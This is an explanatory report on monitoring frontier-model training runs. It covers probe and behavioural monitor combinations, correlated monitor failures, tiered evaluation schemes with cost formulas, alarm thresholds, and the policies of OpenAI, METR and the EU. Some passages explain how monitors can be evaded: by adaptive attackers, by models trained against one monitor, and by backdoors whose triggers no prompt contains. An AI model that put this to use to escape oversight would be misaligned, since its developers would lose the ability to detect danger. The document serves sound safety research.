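The best evidence that internal and behavioural monitors make different mistakes comes from models in use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes with language models that read conversations and judge whether the stakes are high. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe. The weaker monitor could not have helped if both had made the same mistakes.

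For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers combined monitors that detect attempts to get harmful help from a model. They took a weighted average of two monitors' scores:

combined score = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Pairing a probe with a separate text classifier made the system harder to attack than pairing two text classifiers, which brought only modest gains. The researchers attributed the advantage to the correlations between the monitors' predictions. They chose the weight α for each pair using the test set, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

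These studies suggest that a developer should choose monitors that differ in kind. They don't show how much the errors of a probe and an evaluation overlap across the checkpoints of a training run. Two monitors of a conversation process the same text, which might contain the danger, while a probe and an evaluation may use entirely different prompts.

### Predicting which training runs will fail

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, directly measured how much one monitor adds to another during training. They tested whether language models could predict that a training run would fail. They counted a run as failed if its reward collapsed, its loss jumped and did not recover, it produced invalid numbers, or its KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model, rose sharply. They matched each of 100 failed runs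 with two healthy runs from the same source.

Each monitor received records covering 10% of the planned run. These records ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned run before the failure, or at the same points in the matched healthy runs. The language models also received the run's settings and a description of the experiment, while the simpler monitors used only statistics from the curves. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

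| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the main curve | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Boosted decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best language models and the decision trees were about equally accurate, but they could have been right about different runs. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added each language model's prediction to the numeric features. AUROC rose by 0.013 with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.018 with Claude Opus 5, but both 95% intervals included zero.

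Two monitors with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73 would together reach about 0.80 if their errors were independent and their scores followed bell curves. The measured gain was much smaller, so the language models and the numeric features must have relied on largely the same information.

The extra material given to the language models seems to have helped little. With only the settings, or only the first 10% of the run, the two GPT-5.6 models had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The most useful information was in the latest part of the curves, which the decision trees also had.

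In a second test, the monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise a false alarm on about one healthy run in five. The decision trees caught 41% of the failures, while three language models caught between 22% and 36%. A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues had used a KL criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures, so this monitor had an unfair advantage.

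The study concerns training runs that break, not runs that produce dangerous models. Both kinds of monitor also used the run's own log, so the near-zero gain does not measure how much an internal signal adds to a behavioural test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better warnings may come from the data, outputs, gradients and checkpoints, which are not in a log of a few curves.

### Why different monitors can fail together

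Monitors that look independent can share a source of error. The most likely one is the behavioural test that researchers use to calibrate them. Suppose the test fails to bring out the danger at 10% of dangerous checkpoints, and two internal monitors learn from its labels to treat such checkpoints as safe. At the other 90%, each monitor independently misses one in nine. Each then misses 20% overall, as in the earlier example, but together they miss

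10% + 90% × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

This joint miss rate is nearly three times the 4% that independence would give. If researchers scored the pair against the same test, they would label the hidden 10% safe and report a joint miss rate of only about 1%. The monitors would appear to complement each other well because the study would have left out the checkpoints where they fail together.

Gaps in the calibration data can also make monitors fail together. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints after they removed the main sources of dangerous examples from that data, and any other monitor fitted to the same reduced data could have the same gap. Measuring sparse features instead of seven traits would not restore the missing examples. Monitors that measure change from the start of a run can also fail together if the model was already misaligned then.

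Methods that share prompts can also fail together, because all of them can miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains its trigger. Using different prompts for each method would give the developer more chances to include something close to the trigger. Training a model against one monitor can also teach it to evade others that depend on similar evidence.

A developer can look for shared errors by recording which dangerous checkpoints each monitor misses, but a single run has too few dangerous checkpoints for this to work well. In the imagined run, with 10 dangerous checkpoints and two misses per monitor, two monitors with unrelated errors would have no misses in common 62% of the time and exactly one in common 36% of the time. Neither result would rule out a moderate correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so ten from one run provide less evidence than ten from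 separate runs would.

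## Tiered monitoring: cheap signals that trigger expensive evaluations

In tiered monitoring, a developer runs a lightweight monitor on every checkpoint and uses the results to decide where to run a more resource-intensive one. The lightweight monitor can be useful even if it gives no early warning. Nghiem and colleagues propose using their seven-trait monitor this way because it usually raised its alarm at the same checkpoint where the model's behaviour became dangerous.

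### From a signal to a decision

A tiered scheme for the imagined run, in which a model gradually learns to find software vulnerabilities, could have five steps:

1. At every checkpoint, the developer computes a signal, such as a probe's average score on a fixed set of programs.
2. The developer compares the signal with a threshold chosen before the run. If the signal is below it, training continues.
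3. If the signal is above the threshold, software automatically gives the checkpoint a short test, perhaps 50 small tasks that take an hour.
4. If the checkpoint does well enough on the short test, the developer runs a full evaluation, with tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning on the dangerous task.
5. People review the results and decide whether to continue the run, restrict the model, pause training or return to an earlier checkpoint.

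A short test with little elicitation can wrongly dismiss an alarm when a probe has detected an ability that the model does not yet show in its answers. The developer can reduce this risk by using easier tasks and a low pass mark. It would also be sensible to run the full evaluation if the signal stays high for several checkpoints, whatever the result of the short test.

The developer also has to decide beforehand what happens to the run during a full evaluation, which can take weeks. One option is to add restrictions at the first sign of danger and lift them if the evaluation finds nothing. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. After determining on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and concluded on 1 September that Astra met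 the Critical threshold.

### What a tiered scheme costs

Let N be the number of checkpoints, c₁ the cost of computing the signal once and c₂ the cost of one full evaluation. Let p be the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, m the signal's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Without the short test, the expected cost is

N·c₁ + N·[p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]·c₂

The first term is the compute needed to calculate the signal at every checkpoint. The expression in square brackets is the share of checkpoints that the signal flags, made up of dangerous ones and safe ones flagged by mistake.

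In their main test, Nghiem and colleagues measured a miss rate of 1.8% and a false alarm rate of 2.0%. Nobody knows how rare dangerous checkpoints are in ordinary training, but suppose 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The share flagged is then

0.001 × 0.982 + 0.999 × 0.020 ≈ 0.021

The developer would run about 21 full evaluations instead of 1,000. About 1 in 21 flagged checkpoints would be dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all checkpoints.

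About 20 of the 21 evaluations come from false alarms, so the false alarm rate largely determines how many are needed. Halving it to 1% would reduce the number to 11. The persona vector for "evil", which flagged 25.5% of safe checkpoints in the same study, would trigger about 256. A developer who can run at most 50 full evaluations per 1,000 checkpoints can accept a false alarm rate of about 4.9%, and should choose the signal that misses the fewest dangerous checkpoints at that rate.

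The scheme avoids fewer evaluations when dangerous checkpoints are common. In the main test set, where 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, the monitor flagged 218 of 468, so a developer would have avoided only slightly more than half of the evaluations.

The signal must also take little compute. If it flags a share q of the checkpoints, the scheme saves compute only when c₁ is less than (1 − q)c₂. A probe that takes one-sixteenth as much compute as an evaluation easily meets this condition. Over 1,000 checkpoints, the probe and the 21 evaluations would together take as much compute as about 84 evaluations. Under the assumptions in the earlier budget, however, one estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes eight times as much compute as an evaluation, so evaluating every checkpoint would take less compute than using the LLC to choose which ones to evaluate.

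The formula leaves out the cost of calibration. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 calibration runs for each model, with 156 checkpoints in total. A developer who labelled that many checkpoints with full evaluations would recover the cost of the labels after monitoring about 160 more. The developer would also have to pay for the 12 runs, some of which must produce dangerous models, but could reuse the monitor in later runs of the same kind.

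Adding the short test reduces the number of full evaluations further. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the genuine ones. The expected number of full evaluations falls from 21 to about 3, and about one in three of the checkpoints evaluated is dangerous. But the overall miss rate rises from 1.8% to 6.7%, because a dangerous checkpoint now has to be flagged twice before it is fully evaluated. The short test may be worthwhile if each full evaluation takes two weeks of experts' time, but the developer would do better without it if each takes a few hours.

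### Why scheduled evaluations have to continue

A tiered scheme can use fewer resources as its signal gets worse. When Nghiem and colleagues moved their monitor from LoRA fine-tuning to runs that trained all the weights, it missed 21.5% to 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, depending on the statistical method. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 checkpoints, one of them dangerous.

| Conditions | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Expected full evaluations |
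|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.0 |
| All weights trained, if false alarms stayed the same | 21.5% | 2.0% | 20.8 |
| All weights trained, as measured with the random forest | 21.7% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Larger Qwen model, without recalibration | 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, the miss rate is 12 times as high as in the first, but the number of evaluations hardly changes. In the last two rows, the developer runs almost no evaluations and might conclude that training is going well. The developer cannot tell from the cost or the number of alarms that the signal has stopped working.

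A model that becomes dangerous usually stays dangerous for a while, so a monitor has several chances to detect it. If misses were independent, a monitor with a miss rate of 21.5% would miss five dangerous checkpoints in a row about one time in 2,000. But a badly calibrated monitor tends to repeat the same mistake, as happened with the larger Qwen model.

The developer therefore needs to run some full evaluations on a fixed schedule, whether or not the signal raises an alarm. If the developer also evaluates every 50th checkpoint, the expected number of evaluations over 1,000 checkpoints rises from 21 to about 41, which is still only about 4% of the number needed to evaluate every checkpoint. No more than 50 checkpoints then pass between full evaluations. Without the schedule, a danger that the signal cannot detect would go unnoticed until the developer tested the finished model. The developer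 could also set the intervals by effective compute, as some company policies have done.

If a scheduled evaluation finds danger at a checkpoint the signal did not flag, the developer should stop relying on the signal until it has been recalibrated, and should evaluate some of the earlier checkpoints it did not flag. Scheduled evaluations are a poor way to measure the signal's miss rate, because most of them will test safe checkpoints. To measure it, the developer needs checkpoints that are known to be dangerous and were trained by the current method. If the developer tests 59 of these and the signal flags them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. This assumes the checkpoints are independent, so they should come from many separate runs.

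### Setting a threshold when the healthy baseline moves

The signal may change even in a healthy run, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose it rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at every checkpoint in normal training. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the starting level will go off at checkpoint 31 although nothing is wrong.

In the experiments on damage to a small language model, Wang instead used a cumulative-sum test, the running total described earlier, in which small deviations add up. Readings that stay one standard deviation too high would never trigger the fixed alarm, but each one adds 0.5 to the total after the deduction of 0.5, so the total passes 12 after 25 readings.

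The same property makes the test sensitive to harmless drift. In the example of the slowly rising signal, the running total passes 12 at checkpoint 21, ten checkpoints before the fixed alarm goes off. The developer therefore needs a baseline that moves as well:

z_t = (x_t − μ_t)/σ_t

Here x_t is the signal at step t, and μ_t and σ_t are its average and standard deviation at that step in healthy runs. The running total then grows only if the new run departs from the usual path. The step-aware alarm that Nghiem and colleagues used for longer runs works on a similar principle.

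The healthy runs used to set the threshold have to be separate from those used to test it. A developer can always find a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm on a given set of runs, so a false alarm rate of zero on those runs is no evidence about the rate on new runs.

Wang kept the two sets separate, and the alarms still went off in every healthy test run, even though the thresholds were equivalent to 12 to 20 standard deviations. The alarms went off because healthy runs settle at slightly different levels. RankMe was about 813.0 in two of the runs and 814.2 in the third, while its standard deviation was only about 0.5. The third run was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations too high from the start. At that level, the running total gains 1.9 with each reading and passes 12 after seven readings, or 70 steps. Wang's false alarm in that run came after 60 steps.

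One remedy is to measure each run against its own starting point, which removes constant differences between runs. Wang tried this after seeing the first results. It eliminated the false alarm in one of the three healthy runs, but the alarms in the other two came earlier, at 140 and 240 steps instead of 460 and 450. It also hides any misalignment the model already had at the start.

Using several signals makes thresholds harder to set. Wang's five spectral measures had ten alarms in total. A developer can keep the chance of any false alarm during a healthy run at or below 5% by limiting each alarm's rate to 0.5%. This works even if the alarms are related, because the chance that at least one goes off cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances. But with two calibration runs, the measured rate for each alarm can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To be 95% confident that one alarm's rate is below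 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 healthy runs without a false alarm. In a simulation with 12 unrelated signals, Wang set thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series, but on new data at least one signal raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

No developer can train a frontier model 600 times to calibrate an alarm. Wang concludes that the spectral measures do not justify stopping a run automatically. They can be less reliable in a tiered scheme, where a false alarm leads only to a short test. But held-out loss outperformed them in the same experiments, so it would still be a better trigger for this kind of damage.

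### Tiered schemes in published policies

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. It begins with "Pre-Frontier Measures", which consist mainly of cheap benchmarks. The developer can continue with these as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
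- It also scores below set levels on benchmarks related to particular dangers, such as questions about laboratory protocols or tests of finding flaws in code.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions fails, the "Frontier Measures" take effect. The developer then has to look for tasks that are prerequisites for a dangerous capability, and show that the model cannot do them even after a determined effort to elicit them, which can include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results. The developer repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

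METR leaves the benchmark levels blank for each developer to fill in, but recommends setting them conservatively. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, it lists scores of 79% for human experts and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and suggests a trigger well below such scores. It also recommends using scaling laws, which relate performance to training compute, to forecast when a model will cross the thresholds, so that the developer has time to prepare the full evaluation. Unlike the trigger in the cost formula, METR's brings in a stricter set of rules for later models as well as an evaluation.

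The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divides tests into "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". The scalable evaluations are automated and measure proxies for a dangerous capability. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. Deep dives provide further evidence, and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

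Crossing an indicative threshold does not automatically trigger a deep dive. OpenAI's staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the capability level, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. Human judgement can correct for a badly designed test, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict when a deep dive will follow. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so an ability that the automated tests fail to bring out could also escape the deep dive.

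The framework applies these tests to every covered model before deployment but does not require them at every checkpoint during development. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. The framework was still in force when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, although the company was already rewriting it. OpenAI is also working on a framework to codify its guidelines on safety documentation for frontier training. In November, OpenAI added that it evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If this reliability falls, the developer has reason to rely less on signals that use the model's written reasoning.

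The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, also has two levels of testing. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points. A company can define these points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what tools it has. Depending on the results, the company may then need to do a deeper assessment.

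These three schemes use test scores, compute, elapsed time, training data and stages of development as triggers, all of which an outsider can check more easily than a probe's reading. None of them lists a measurement of the model's internal state, but the Code gives its trigger points only as examples, so a company could presumably add an internal signal.

OpenAI's activity monitoring starts with an internal signal, the model's activations. In later stages, automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.

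This is a tiered scheme in use during frontier training, but it addresses a different question from the cost formula. The classifiers check individual sessions for signs of dangerous behavior. A checkpoint could have a dangerous ability but not use it in any of its training tasks, and the classifiers would then have nothing to flag.

OpenAI may learn more about internal triggers from Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, and that monitoring training runs is one of the assessment's main purposes.

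### Probes that decide when to consult a language model

The best-documented example of an internal signal that triggers a more expensive check comes from models in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes when it processes a user's prompt, so the best ones cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the prompt.

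Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. The language model classifies only the prompts that score in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scored 0.05 would pass, one that scored 0.95 would count as an attack, and one that scored 0.6 would go to the language model.

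When the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either model alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade could also outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, this would mean referring only about 2% of prompts, assuming they are of average length. Google DeepMind has put its misuse probes into production in Gemini, but the cascade results come from the researchers' tests.

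The probes had trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, where a harmful request may occupy only a small part of the text. Averaging the scores of all the tokens then dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe with several parts, each of which uses only the token it scores highest. This improved performance on long prompts, but the researchers' methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade detection.

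A developer could use the same design to choose which checkpoints to evaluate, but several things that make it work for prompts are different in training:

| | Prompts to a model in use | Checkpoints in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the probe reads | Stays the same between updates | Changes at every checkpoint |
| Number of cases | Very large | Often a few hundred |
| Labelled examples of danger | Fairly easy to collect or write | Require dangerous models |
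| Time needed for the expensive check | Usually seconds | Hours to weeks |
| Effect of one miss | One harmful request gets through | A dangerous model may continue training |

The upper threshold is also less useful in training than in screening prompts, where a very high score can justify an immediate refusal because a mistake inconveniences only one user. A very high score for a checkpoint might justify pausing the run at once, but the developer would still need the full evaluation to find out what the model can do and how strongly to protect its weights.

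The lower threshold carries more risk. A service that handles millions of prompts can have people or a language model review a random sample of the prompts the probe passed, and soon find out whether it is missing attacks. In a training run, a similar sample would contain only a few checkpoints, perhaps none of them dangerous. The probe can also drift, so the developer would have to recheck it and both thresholds repeatedly during the run.
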